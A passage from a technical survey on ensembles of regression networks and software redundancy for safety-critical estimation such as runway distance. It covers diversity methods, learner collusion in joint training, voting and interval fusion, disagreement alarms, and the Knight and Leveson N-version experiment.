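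Abe and colleagues tested the value of mixing architectures in image classification. They formed 1,050 mixed ensembles from 31 architectures for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and 427 from 92 architectures for ImageNet. Each ensemble consisted of four separately trained networks with similar individual performance. They compared these with ensembles of four networks sharing one architecture, on ordinary test images and on images from a different distribution. For ImageNet, the latter came from ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet pictures degraded by effects such as noise and blur.

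When the members were equally good on average, the mixed ensembles usually had a slightly lower loss, including on degraded images. But the best ensembles had the best individual members, even though these members were the least diverse. The more accurate architectures made very similar predictions, so mixing them added little. Weaker architectures disagreed much more, but not enough to make up for their larger errors.

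A developer who cares about average loss should therefore improve the members first and vary the architecture second. The right choice is less clear for a developer worried about joint failures. Abe and colleagues measured average loss, which does not show how often all four members were badly wrong on the same image. A mixed ensemble could have a slightly worse average but fewer such images, and their results neither confirm nor rule this out. Their models also predicted categories, not quantities such as distances or loads.

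### Different input features

Members can also receive different inputs. This can reduce error correlation much more than different starting weights do, because one misleading input no longer affects every member. But each member may then lack information it needs.

Suppose the quantity to be estimated is the sum of two unrelated quantities, a and b, each with a standard deviation of 10 m. One ensemble member receives only a and uses the average value of b, while the other receives only b and uses the average value of a. Their errors are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 m. Averaging the two estimates reduces the standard deviation of the error to 7.1 m, but a single model that receives both inputs can add them and make no error.

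The trade-off is far better if each input is enough alone. If a and b are two noisy measurements of the same distance, separate models can both be accurate, and they err together only to the extent that the noise is shared or the models misinterpret it in the same way. Splitting one camera image into parts rarely achieves this, since glare or fog can affect all the parts, so a stronger version uses physically different sensors.

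### Rewarding members for differing

The methods so far leave members to differ by chance or by design. Negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao developed in the 1990s, changes the loss instead. As given by Zou (2025), in *Self-Error Adjustment*, the loss for member i on one example is

eᵢ = ½(fᵢ − y)² + λpᵢ, where pᵢ = (fᵢ − f̄) Σ (fⱼ − f̄)

The sum covers all the other members, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Since the members' distances from their own mean add up to zero, the sum equals −(fᵢ − f̄), and therefore

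pᵢ = −(fᵢ − f̄)²

The term pᵢ, called a penalty, is zero when the member agrees exactly with the ensemble mean and negative otherwise. It lowers the loss more the further the member moves from the mean.

Training adjusts each prediction according to the slope of its loss. The standard calculation starts from the first form of pᵢ, treats f̄ and the other members' predictions as fixed, and gives the slope

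(fᵢ − y) − λ(fᵢ − f̄) = (1 − λ)(fᵢ − y) + λ(f̄ − y)

so each member responds to a mixture of its own error and the ensemble's error. At λ = 0, the members train independently. At λ = 1, only the ensemble's error matters. In the earlier example with errors of +3, +9 and −6 m, the average is 2 m too high. At λ = 0.5, the slope for the third member is −2, so training raises its estimate, although only a third as strongly as at λ = 0. At λ = 1, its slope is +2, so training lowers an estimate that is already 6 m too low in order to correct the average.

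Values of λ above 1 are dangerous. Brown and colleagues derived an upper limit of M/(M − 1), which is 1.25 for five members, and Zou uses an approximate argument to lower it to 1.125. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the limit should be 1. The slopes above are also those of a single loss for the whole ensemble,

½ Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (λ/2) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

where both sums cover all the members. The older limit ensures that one member cannot reduce this loss indefinitely by moving alone, but two members can still move in opposite directions. Suppose all the members are correct and training shifts one up by a and another down by a. The average stays correct, the first term rises by a² and the second subtracts λa², so the loss changes by (1 − λ)a². With λ above 1 this is negative, so larger shifts always reduce the loss.

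### Learner collusion

At λ = 1, every member trains on the squared error of the ensemble's average, which is called joint training. Jeffares and colleagues found that joint training works worse than training the members separately, even though it minimizes the ensemble's error, which is what matters in use. On ImageNet, separate training was more accurate for all eight architectures they tested, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. With five ResNet-18 networks, the accuracy was 68.1% for separate training and 62.7% for joint training.

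They attribute this to "learner collusion", in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of adding 50 m to one and subtracting 50 m from another. Joint training does not penalize such shifts, so nothing keeps the members individually accurate. The formula above suggests why the effect appears mainly near λ = 1. Opposite shifts add (1 − λ)a² to the loss, which at λ = 0.9 is a tenth of the amount under independent training and at λ = 1 is zero.

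Jeffares and colleagues also show that in regression, training with an intermediate value of λ is equivalent to training each member separately with an altered target. The slope formula implies that the target shifts in the opposite direction to the ensemble's error, by λ/(1 − λ) times the size of that error. If the ensemble's prediction is 2 m too high and λ = 0.9, each member trains towards a target 18 m below the true value.

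To look for learner collusion, they trained regression ensembles on four tables of data and varied the weight from 0 to 1. Three results support the explanation:

- Diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most weights, then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's mean squared error.
- They subtracted from each member its average offset from the ensemble, which does not change the ensemble's predictions. At a weight of 1 this typically removed about half of the diversity, so much of it consisted of constant shifts in opposite directions.
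- They removed randomly chosen members after training, repeating this 100 times for each model. The error rose much more in ensembles trained with weights near 1 than in the others.

The last result matters most for a redundant system. If one member is 50 m too high and another 50 m too low, their average can be exact while both are running, but if one shuts down, the remaining estimate is off by 50 m. The members also can't check each other, because they disagree by 100 m even when nothing is wrong. A designer who needs each member to be usable alone should therefore avoid joint training, even if it gives a low average error.

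The effect on accuracy varies. On one of the four regression data sets, the large rise in diversity hardly changed the ensemble's test error. In classification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, jointly trained ensembles fitted the training data much better than new data. Jeffares and colleagues generally recommend independent training, but they still consider weights between 0 and 1 a possible direction because the problems usually appeared only near 1.

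### When disagreement harms accurate models

Rewarding disagreement can backfire in ways other than learner collusion. Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers on four data sets, usually with four networks of the same architecture per ensemble. They added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalized disagreement, and tried four measures of disagreement and a range of strengths. Their small networks included ResNet 8, which has 8 layers, and their large ones included ResNet 18. The table compares the results with those of standard deep ensembles, and a change counts only if it exceeds two standard errors.

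| Training | Members | Ensembles | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rewarded | Small | 85 | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Disagreement rewarded | Large | 134 | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Disagreement penalized | Small | 82 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Disagreement penalized | Large | 155 | 26% | 50% | 24% |

Rewarding disagreement usually helped small networks and hurt large ones. Penalizing it usually hurt small networks or made no difference to them, and was about as likely to help large networks as to hurt them. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet 18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with standard training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% with a strong one.

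Abe and colleagues explain this by noting that the reward applies to every input, including those the ensemble already gets right. Large classifiers are correct and highly confident on most inputs. If three networks each give the right category a probability of nearly 100%, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less confident, which makes the average worse. Small networks make more uncertain or wrong predictions, for which disagreement can be useful. The inputs on which the reward increased disagreement most were largely ones that a standard ensemble already classified correctly, which supports this explanation.

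Under this explanation, regression should be different, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Abe and colleagues tested this by training large networks with squared error, and found that rewarding disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles. But the targets were CIFAR image categories coded as numbers, not measured quantities, so this is weak evidence about regression. The same cancellation that makes diversity useful in regression also makes false diversity possible, and Jeffares and colleagues demonstrated this learner collusion on real regression data.

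### A comparison on regression data

Zou compares several methods on nine regression data sets with 74 to 8,192 examples, using small three-layer networks. The results are averages over ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members and five splits into training and test sets. The methods include bagging, negative correlation learning, snapshot ensembles, which save one network at several points during training, and soft gradient boosting, which trains members simultaneously to correct one another's remaining errors. Zou's own method, self-error adjustment, resembles negative correlation learning but separates a member's own error from its interaction with the others, and allows a wider range of weights. The table gives the RMSE, so lower is better.

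| Data set | Examples | Bagging | Snapshot | Soft boosting | Negative correlation | Self-error adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyrim | 74 | 0.577 | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.587 | 0.523 |
| triazines | 186 | 0.931 | 0.848 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.766 |
| bodyfat | 252 | 0.190 | 0.308 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.158 |
| eunite2001 | 367 | 0.417 | 0.485 | 0.424 | 0.413 | 0.382 |
| mpg | 392 | 0.922 | 0.838 | 0.621 | 0.605 | 0.503 |
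| housing | 506 | 0.447 | 0.510 | 0.443 | 0.410 | 0.368 |
| mg | 1,385 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.536 | 0.525 | 0.481 |
| abalone | 4,177 | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.643 | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| cpusmall | 8,192 | 0.434 | 0.444 | 0.407 | 0.394 | 0.334 |

Negative correlation learning did better than bagging on eight of the nine data sets, though by only about 1% on two of them. Snapshot ensembles did worse than bagging on seven. These results fit the idea that rewarding differences between models can help in regression, at least with small networks and little data.

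However, the advantage over bagging may partly reflect accuracy that bagging loses by resampling the data. One of the 11 values of λ that Zou tried was zero, which means training the models independently on all the data, but the comparison doesn't report those results separately. The lead of self-error adjustment may also be overstated. Zou tried 21 settings for it and describes an 80/20 split into training and test data, with no third set for choosing among the settings. If the test data determined the choice, the reported errors are too low, and self-error adjustment benefits most because it had more settings. The comparison also reports only RMSE, so it doesn't show whether any method made large errors coincide less often.

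### Locally independent predictions

Negative correlation learning rewards disagreement on the training examples, where the right answers are known and members should ideally agree. In 2020, Andrew Ross, Weiwei Pan, Leo Celi and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed an alternative that allows members to agree on the training data but encourages them to respond differently to small changes in the input.

The gradient of a model at an input, written ∇f, lists how quickly its prediction changes as each input variable changes. For a small change ε, the prediction changes by approximately ∇f·ε. If ε is random and equally likely to point in any direction, the correlation between the changes in two models' predictions is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The changes are uncorrelated when the gradients are at right angles. The training loss therefore adds a penalty for every pair of members:

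loss = Σ (prediction loss of each member) + λ Σ cos²(∇fᵢ, ∇fⱼ)

averaged over the training inputs. Squaring the cosine penalizes gradients that point in opposite directions as well as those that point the same way.

For example, suppose a runway's apparent width and apparent length both indicate its distance in every training image. Two ordinary networks might both rely mostly on width. With the penalty, one can rely on width and the other on length, and both can still be accurate. On an unusually wide runway, only the first would be badly wrong. But if only one feature in the data predicts the distance, any member that doesn't use it will lose accuracy.

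The measured gains are modest. In a survey of published results, Abe and colleagues report that locally independent training improved accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on nine of ten data sets and by less than 3 on the tenth. Those results concern classification accuracy, but the method is mainly intended to make models behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Even on those inputs, gradients at right angles make only the models' responses to small input changes uncorrelated. Two models can meet this condition perfectly and still both be 200 m off if they learned from recorded distances containing the same error.

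## Combining continuous outputs and detecting disagreement

Each member of an ensemble produces its own number, but the surrounding system needs a single one. It also needs a warning when that number is unreliable, and disagreement among the members could serve as that warning. Combining outputs and detecting disagreement are both harder when the outputs are numbers than when they are categories.

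### Why comparing numbers needs a threshold

Three classifiers that output "runway", "runway" and "road" have a clear majority, but three accurate regression models may output 1,002, 998 and 1,001 m, which gives no majority because no two values are identical. A comparator, which checks whether outputs agree, must therefore treat two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than a set threshold.

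No disagreement threshold can accept every pair of acceptable estimates and also reject every pair that contains an unacceptable one. If the system tolerates errors of up to 30 m, two acceptable estimates can differ by as much as 60 m, one 30 m too low and the other 30 m too high. A threshold below 60 m will therefore reject some acceptable pairs. But a threshold of 60 m accepts estimates of 1,000 and 1,060 m when the true distance is 1,000 m, although the second is outside the tolerance.

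Agreement within a threshold also doesn't divide outputs into clear groups. With a threshold of 15 m, 990 m and 1,000 m agree, as do 1,000 m and 1,010 m, but 990 m and 1,010 m do not. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998) note this lack of transitivity and that it becomes more of a problem as the number of outputs grows. A voter that looks for a group of agreeing outputs may give different answers depending on which output it starts from.

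Outputs can all agree within a chosen threshold even when most of them are wrong. *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, describes five programs that output 3.4, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.3. With a threshold slightly above 0.1, all five agree. If the correct answer is 3.5 and the permitted error is 0.1, only the first output is acceptable. The median (3.3) and the mean (3.32) are both wrong, while an output chosen at random would be acceptable one time in five.

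Kim and colleagues suggest using the output of the program that did best in earlier tests. This usually worked better than choosing at random, although in several cases the most reliable program was wrong and a random choice was right. Their experiments used conventional programs, but several networks with a similar bias could produce the same pattern of outputs.

### The consistent comparison problem

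Ensemble members can also disagree because of comparisons they make internally. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, identified this problem in N-version programming, where developers build several programs separately from one specification and the system compares or votes on their outputs. They show that if the programs make decisions by comparing finite-precision numbers, nothing can guarantee that they will make the same decisions. Correct programs can then produce completely different outputs, and the system may reach no consensus even though no program has failed.

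For example, suppose the specification requires each program to output the distance to the nearest obstacle at least 2 m tall. There is a post 300 m ahead and a tower 900 m ahead. One program calculates the post's height as 2.0001 m and outputs 300 m. Another calculates it as 1.9999 m and outputs 900 m. The calculated heights differ by a fifth of a millimeter, but the outputs differ by 600 m.

A comparator threshold of 600 m would be useless, and rounding the heights first does not help because two nearly equal heights can still round to different values. The programs could instead agree on one height before comparing it with 2 m, but they would then have to exchange values partway through the calculation, and an error in the agreed height would affect all of them.

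A network whose output changes smoothly with its input does not have this problem on its own. However, many systems make a decision before the regression, such as choosing which object in the image to measure. Learned models might easily differ by 10 cm in their estimates of the post's height, so they would decide differently on far more inputs than conventional programs that differ only in rounding.

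### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose the true distance to a runway is 1,000 m, the error limit is 30 m, and three members output 1,002, 998 and 1,060 m. The mean is 1,020 m, which is within the limit. But the mean shifts by a third of each member's error, so if two members are exact, an error above 90 m in the third puts the mean outside the limit. The median is 1,002 m, and would still be 1,002 m if the third output were 5,000 m.

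With an odd number of members, the median can fail only if more than half of them fail in the same direction, whether or not their failures are independent. If the outputs are 1,058, 1,062 and 1,001 m, the median is 1,058 m, which is outside tolerance even though one member is nearly exact. The mean, 1,040 m, is also outside tolerance, but by less. If two members fail in opposite directions, as with outputs of 940, 1,001 and 1,060 m, the median is still accurate.

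Whether the mean or the median is better depends on how the errors are distributed. In the runway example with independent normal errors, the median of three has a standard deviation of 6.7 m, compared with 5.8 m for the mean. The median exceeds the limit on about 11 inputs per million, and the mean on about 0.2. For the three models that are exact on 99% of inputs and off by 100 m in either direction on the rest, the mean fails on about 3% of inputs. The median fails on about 0.015%, because two of the models must be off in the same direction. The median is therefore the better choice when the main concern is rare, large errors in single members.

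Flight control systems have long used the median, called mid-value selection. Davis (1987), in *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, describes a version that NASA engineers designed for an experimental helicopter control system. Four computers ran different versions of the control program, and every 50 milliseconds a voter combined their outputs into one value for each control. When all four channels were working, the voter ignored the oldest output and took the median of the other three. One advantage is that the selected value jumps around less than if the voter sometimes picked an extreme.

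A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, discards the k lowest and k highest outputs and averages the rest. With five outputs of 995, 998, 1,002, 1,005 and 1,060 m and k = 1, it averages the middle three and gives about 1,002 m. If at most k members fail, every output left after trimming lies within the range of the acceptable ones, so the trimmed mean is acceptable too. With five members and k = 1, the trimmed mean tolerates one failure of any size and the median tolerates two, but the trimmed mean averages out more of the ordinary errors. With three members and k = 1, the trimmed mean is the median.

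### Choosing the most cautious value

If only one direction of error is dangerous, the system can use the most cautious output, such as the lowest estimate of the distance to an obstacle or the highest estimate of braking distance. If the outputs of 1,058, 1,062 and 1,001 m were distances to an obstacle, the lowest would be only 1 m too high, while the median would be 58 m too high.

A dangerous failure now requires every member to fail in the dangerous direction. With independent normal errors and the usual 30 m limit, this happens on about 2.5 inputs in a billion for three members. Taking the lowest estimate also biases the result towards caution, and the bias grows with the number of members. The lowest of three estimates is on average 8.5 m too low, and the lowest of ten is 15 m too low. A single member that wrongly outputs zero can also stop the vehicle for as long as the fault lasts.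 The rule gives no protection if a shared error makes all members overestimate.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, applies the same idea to sensors that output an interval of possible values instead of a single number. In his example, a relief valve must open when the pressure in a reaction vessel exceeds a maximum. An interval can lie partly above that maximum, so the designer has to decide whether the valve should open in that case. Marzullo opens it if any pressure in the interval is too high and accepts that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. For a program that must not inject a catalyst below a minimum pressure, he permits injection only if every pressure in the interval is high enough.

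### Combining intervals when some are wrong

Marzullo also gives a rule for combining intervals from n sensors when at most f of the intervals miss the true value. The rule outputs the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least n − f of the intervals. A computer can find this range quickly by sorting the endpoints of the intervals and counting how many intervals overlap at each one.

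The output range must contain the true value, because at least n − f sensors are right and so the true value lies in at least n − f intervals. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo’s Sensor Fusion Interval*, checked this proof with a theorem prover.

In the runway example, each member's interval could extend 30 m on either side of its estimate. Outputs of 1,002, 998 and 1,060 m give these intervals:

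- 972 to 1,032 m
- 968 to 1,028 m
- 1,030 to 1,090 m

With n = 3 and f = 1, the rule uses the values that lie in at least two intervals. These run from 972 to 1,028 m and from 1,030 to 1,032 m. Because the rule always outputs one unbroken interval, the output is 972 to 1,032 m, which includes the gap between 1,028 and 1,030 m and contains the true distance.

The guarantee fails if more than f sensors are wrong. For example, outputs of 1,058, 1,062 and 1,001 m give a combined interval of 1,028 to 1,088 m, which does not contain the true distance. Marzullo suggests treating any sensor whose interval lies entirely outside the combined one as faulty. If the third output had been 990 m, the combined interval would have been 1,032 to 1,088 m, and this test would have marked the only accurate member as faulty.

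Marzullo's method assumes that sensors fail independently, but the proof requires only that at most f of them are wrong. Independence matters because it makes a small f credible. For three networks that learned from the same incomplete data, f = 1 may be too optimistic, and with f = 2 the result would run from the lowest end of any interval to the highest.

The combined interval's width also depends on how many sensors may be wrong:

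- If fewer than a third may be wrong, it is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor. Tolerating one faulty sensor in this sense takes at least four.
- If fewer than half may be wrong, it is no wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be faulty and its interval uselessly wide.
- If half or more may be wrong, it can be wider than every sensor's interval.

A small change in one input can also greatly change the result. Suppose the intervals are 960 to 1,040 m, 990 to 1,000 m and 1,041 to 1,100 m, and f = 1. The combined interval is 990 to 1,000 m. If the third interval's lower end moves down by 1 m, it touches the first interval, and the combined interval becomes 990 to 1,040 m. Rushby warns that such a jump could pass through the control system to the actuators and affect the vehicle's safety.

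Ulrich Schmid and Klaus Schossmaier proposed a rule that avoids these jumps. Its interval runs from the (f + 1)th largest lower end to the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, which gives 990 to 1,040 m both before and after the change. According to Rushby, this interval always contains Marzullo's, so the guarantee still holds. The interval can be somewhat wider than Marzullo's in ordinary cases, but its worst-case width is the same.

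### What disagreement can detect

Disagreement between members can warn the system of errors, but only some of them. On a given input, member i's error can be written as a part c that all members share plus an individual part uᵢ:

fᵢ = y + c + uᵢ

where fᵢ is the member's estimate and y is the true value. The difference between two members is then

fᵢ − fⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ

Both y and c cancel. Suppose the true distance is 1,000 m and the individual errors are −2, +2 and 0 m. Without a shared error, the outputs are 998, 1,002 and 1,000 m. With a shared error of 60 m, they are 1,058, 1,062 and 1,060 m. The members disagree by the same amounts both times, so no threshold on disagreement can distinguish the two cases.

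Disagreement can be uninformative even about failures that involve the individual parts of the members' errors. If two members' errors have equal variances, the difference between their outputs is uncorrelated with the error of their average, because the covariance is half the difference of the variances. If the errors are also jointly normal, the two quantities are independent. The same holds for more members if every pair has the same correlation. With three members and ρ = 0.6, the average fails on about 4.6 inputs in 10,000, regardless of how much the members disagree.

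An alarm based on disagreement is therefore useful only when the errors depart from this simple pattern. One member might break down and make a much larger error than the others, or some inputs might be harder, so that both the disagreement and the average's error tend to be larger on them. Neither departure helps the alarm detect a large shared error on an input where the members' individual errors remain small.

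### False alarms and missed failures

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more failures. Consider two members whose individual errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6.3 m, as in the runway example with ρ = 0.6. The difference between their outputs has a standard deviation of 8.9 m. The table shows how often each threshold causes a false alarm when both members work normally, and how often it misses an extra error of 60 m in one member or in both.

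| Threshold | False alarms | Missed, one member off by 60 m | Missed, both off by 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 2.5% | 0.0004% | 97.5% |
| 30 m | 0.08% | 0.04% | 99.92% |
| 40 m | 0.0008% | 1.3% | 99.999% |
| 50 m | practically 0 | 13% | practically 100% |

At 30 estimates a second, the 30 m threshold gives about 86 false alarms an hour and the 40 m threshold about one. The designer can therefore choose a threshold that reasonably balances false alarms against missed errors in one member. Changing the threshold does not help detect the shared error, because the few alarms in the last column are the usual false alarms.

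A system can also require disagreement to persist before acting on it. In the NASA helicopter tests, the mid-value voter compared each channel's average difference from the others with a tolerance of 4% of the signal's amplitude. It declared a channel faulty only if the difference stayed above the tolerance for 20 cycles, or about a second. This avoids rejecting a channel because of a brief spike, but an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s travels about 70 m in that time. For camera-based models, waiting also prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because an error caused by the scene can persist through many similar images.

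Davis compared this voter with four others in simulations that injected six kinds of fault. When one channel drifted away from the others, with 1% noise, the mid-value voter detected 73.7% of the faults. The residual voter detected all of them but wrongly flagged healthy channels about 5% of the time. It differed from the mid-value voter in its calculations as well as in not waiting before flagging a channel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

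None of the five voters reliably detected a constant offset, in which a faulty channel follows the signal at a fixed distance from its true value. Davis suggests the tolerances may have been too loose. When two of the four channels had this fault, the voters could not identify the correct pair. These were faults injected into conventional signals, but a constant bias in a learned model would be difficult to detect for the same reason.

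### What happens after an alarm

The right response to disagreement depends on whether the system can safely stop using the estimate. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 used two separately programmed computers. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set delay, the system disconnected. Two members are enough for this because the system does not need to identify which one is wrong.

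A system that must continue to operate and relies on comparison alone needs at least three members, so that it can exclude one that disagrees with the other two. In the NASA design, the mid-value voter restored an excluded channel if its values stayed within tolerance for 40 cycles, or about two seconds. After excluding two of the four channels, the voter used the more recent of the remaining two outputs. It could not detect a third failure, so Davis recommends maintenance after the second exclusion.

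Excluding the outlying member can increase the error if the other two members share a mistake. If the true value is about 1,000 m and the outputs are 1,058, 1,062 and 1,001 m, the system would probably exclude the accurate member. The alarm would then stop because the remaining two agree closely, although their estimate is about 60 m too high. It may be safer not to exclude any member of a learned ensemble after a large disagreement unless independent evidence shows which one is wrong. An aircraft could instead switch to another source of position or abandon the landing. Both options require an acceptable false alarm rate, since frequent aborted landings use time and fuel and add other risks.

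### Ensemble spread on unfamiliar inputs

Instead of setting off an alarm at a fixed threshold, a system can use the spread among members as a continuous estimate of uncertainty. If each member also predicts a standard deviation σᵢ for its own error, the usual way to combine them gives

total variance = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The first term is the uncertainty the members themselves predict, and the second is their diversity. Suppose three members each predict a standard deviation of 10 m. If they output 1,002, 998 and 1,060 m, the combined standard deviation is 30 m, which is a useful warning. If they output 1,058, 1,062 and 1,060 m, it is only 10.1 m, so a true distance of 1,000 m would be about six standard deviations away.

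Under distribution shift, the spread of an ensemble's predictions grows if its members extrapolate from the training data in different ways. For example, networks with different starting weights might respond differently to a camera fault unlike anything in their training data. But the spread also depends on the width of the networks, as Dern and colleagues showed for simplified networks.

The networks' own predicted uncertainties have a similar weakness. Valentin and colleagues expect them to be reliable only on data to which a network generalizes well, and warn that on other inputs the network may be highly confident and severely wrong. Including these uncertainties in the total variance may therefore not make up for a spread that is too small.

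The spread can also stay small under a severe shift. Suppose every training image shows a runway 45 m wide and all members have learned to judge distance from its apparent width. A runway 60 m wide at a distance of 1,000 m looks as wide as a 45 m runway at 750 m. All members would estimate about 750 m, and on a clear image they might agree to within a few meters, because the runway's unfamiliar real width doesn't make them behave differently.

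Developers sometimes correct an uncertainty estimate by multiplying it by a constant chosen to match the errors on validation data. This would not solve the runway problem. If the spread is 10 m and the error is 250 m, the constant would have to be at least 25, which would make the uncertainties on ordinary inputs far too large. It is more useful to collect images with different kinds of shift and count how often the ensemble's error exceeds the tolerance while its spread is below the alarm threshold. A strong correlation between spread and average error could hide these cases if there are only a few of them.

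### A check based on the shape of a runway

The landing system of Valentin and colleagues compares a single network's outputs with the known geometry of the runway, not with other models. Besides locating the four runway corners, called keypoints, the network predicts a standard deviation for each of their horizontal and vertical coordinates. Training uses a loss called the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate has the form

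(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ

where y is the true coordinate, μ is the prediction and σ is its predicted standard deviation. A large σ reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the second term, so the network learns to predict high uncertainty only where its errors tend to be large.

The check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals:

1. The system finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.
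2. It calculates where the runway's corners should appear in the image from that position and orientation.
3. It measures the remaining differences from the predicted corners, divides them by the predicted standard deviations, and adds up their squares, after a correction for having fitted the position to the same corners.
4. It rejects the whole set of predictions if this total is too large.

The four corners have eight coordinates, while position and orientation have six unknowns, so two degrees of freedom remain for the check. If the errors are normal and the predicted standard deviations are correct, the probability that the total exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t/2). A threshold of about 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 images, which is still about 108 an hour at 30 images a second.

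To test the check, Valentin and colleagues took the network's predictions on their validation images and simulated an error in which the far end of the runway appeared 184 m from its true position. The totals were clearly separate from those of the unaltered predictions, which closely matched the theoretical distribution. This is good evidence that the check can detect a large error at one end of the runway. The test covered only one artificial error of one size, so it provides little evidence about smaller errors or those that affect all four corners.

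The published algorithm appears to contain a mistake in its last step. It calculates the probability density of the total and rejects the predictions if the density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, a large mismatch produces a large total with a low density, so this rule would accept bad predictions and reject good ones. According to the paper's text, the system should reject large totals, and implementations should do that instead.

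The check is also sensitive to the predicted standard deviations. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, the totals are 44% larger, and a false alarm rate intended to be 1 in 1,000 becomes about 8 in 1,000. Increasing the predicted standard deviations corrects this, but increasing them too much makes real faults harder to detect. Valentin and colleagues explain this effect correctly, but in one passage they claim the opposite, that slightly overestimating the uncertainty keeps the check more sensitive.

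If the corner errors share a cause, the system may accept a false position. The fitting step removes any part of the errors that a different position or orientation could explain, just as subtracting two members' outputs removes their shared error. Subtraction removes only one pattern of error, but fitting can remove six independent patterns. For example, moving all four corners slightly to the right looks almost the same as turning the camera slightly to the left. The corner errors don't have to be perfectly correlated, because the system will accept any errors that together resemble a view from another position.

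Suppose an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 200 m apart, and the network locates the corners of the wrong one. The corners fit a real runway, so the check raises no alarm, but the calculated position is 200 m to the side of the true one. Several such networks would agree on the false position if they all chose the wrong runway, but a working satellite receiver could reveal the error.

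## Why independently built versions fail on the same inputs

Comparing the members of an ensemble can expose an error only if they do not all share it, so the value of redundancy depends on how often separately built components fail on the same input. Software engineers began to study this in the 1970s. Most of their evidence concerns conventional programs with true-or-false outputs, but their mathematical explanation of shared failures applies to regression almost unchanged.

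### The N-version conjecture

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s because copies of a single program all contain the same mistakes. The method relies on the idea that independent work makes it improbable that leftover design faults will cause similar errors in two or more versions at once. Avizienis called this a conjecture in 1985, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

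The claim that independently built versions have a "low probability" of similar errors is too vague to test. Reliability calculations usually relied on the stronger assumption that the versions fail independently.

Proponents argued that if two programs are unlikely to share a fault, a developer can test them on huge numbers of inputs by comparing their outputs, without working out the right answers. They also argued that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* recounts a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Swedish State Railways already ran pairs of programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

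### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, designed an experiment large enough to test statistically whether separately written programs fail independently, and published the full results in 1986. They had 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each write a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, and Knight and Leveson counted the run as a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

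The students worked separately and asked questions about the specification only by email. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson generated different tests for each program because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. They also supplied a function for comparing real numbers so that they would not mistake rounding differences for failures.

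They then ran every version on one million random inputs and checked the outputs against a separate reference program. A real system that encountered one unusual radar event every ten minutes would take about 20 years to encounter a million.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000.

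But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. To judge whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate P, the probability that at least two versions fail on the same input if failures are independent. With n tests and K observed joint failures, they calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would produce about 126 joint failures. The observed count was about ten times that. The z statistic was 100.51, and a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

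Larger groups of versions failed together even more often relative to what independence predicts. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, whereas fewer than one such input would be expected in the whole experiment if versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

A shared teacher or classroom does not explain these common failures, because versions written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One version from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, when about 2 would be expected if they failed independently. Another Virginia version failed on only 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions also failed on all 71.

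### Shared mistakes and shared hard cases

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of these involved two or more versions. Many were mistakes in geometry. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by calculating the angle they form at one of the points. If they are in line, the angle is 0° or 180°, depending on which point is the vertex, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 inputs where the second failed.

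Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons give the same result in exact arithmetic but can differ at a computer's limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input in only eight cases. The same mistake can therefore cause failures on mostly different inputs.

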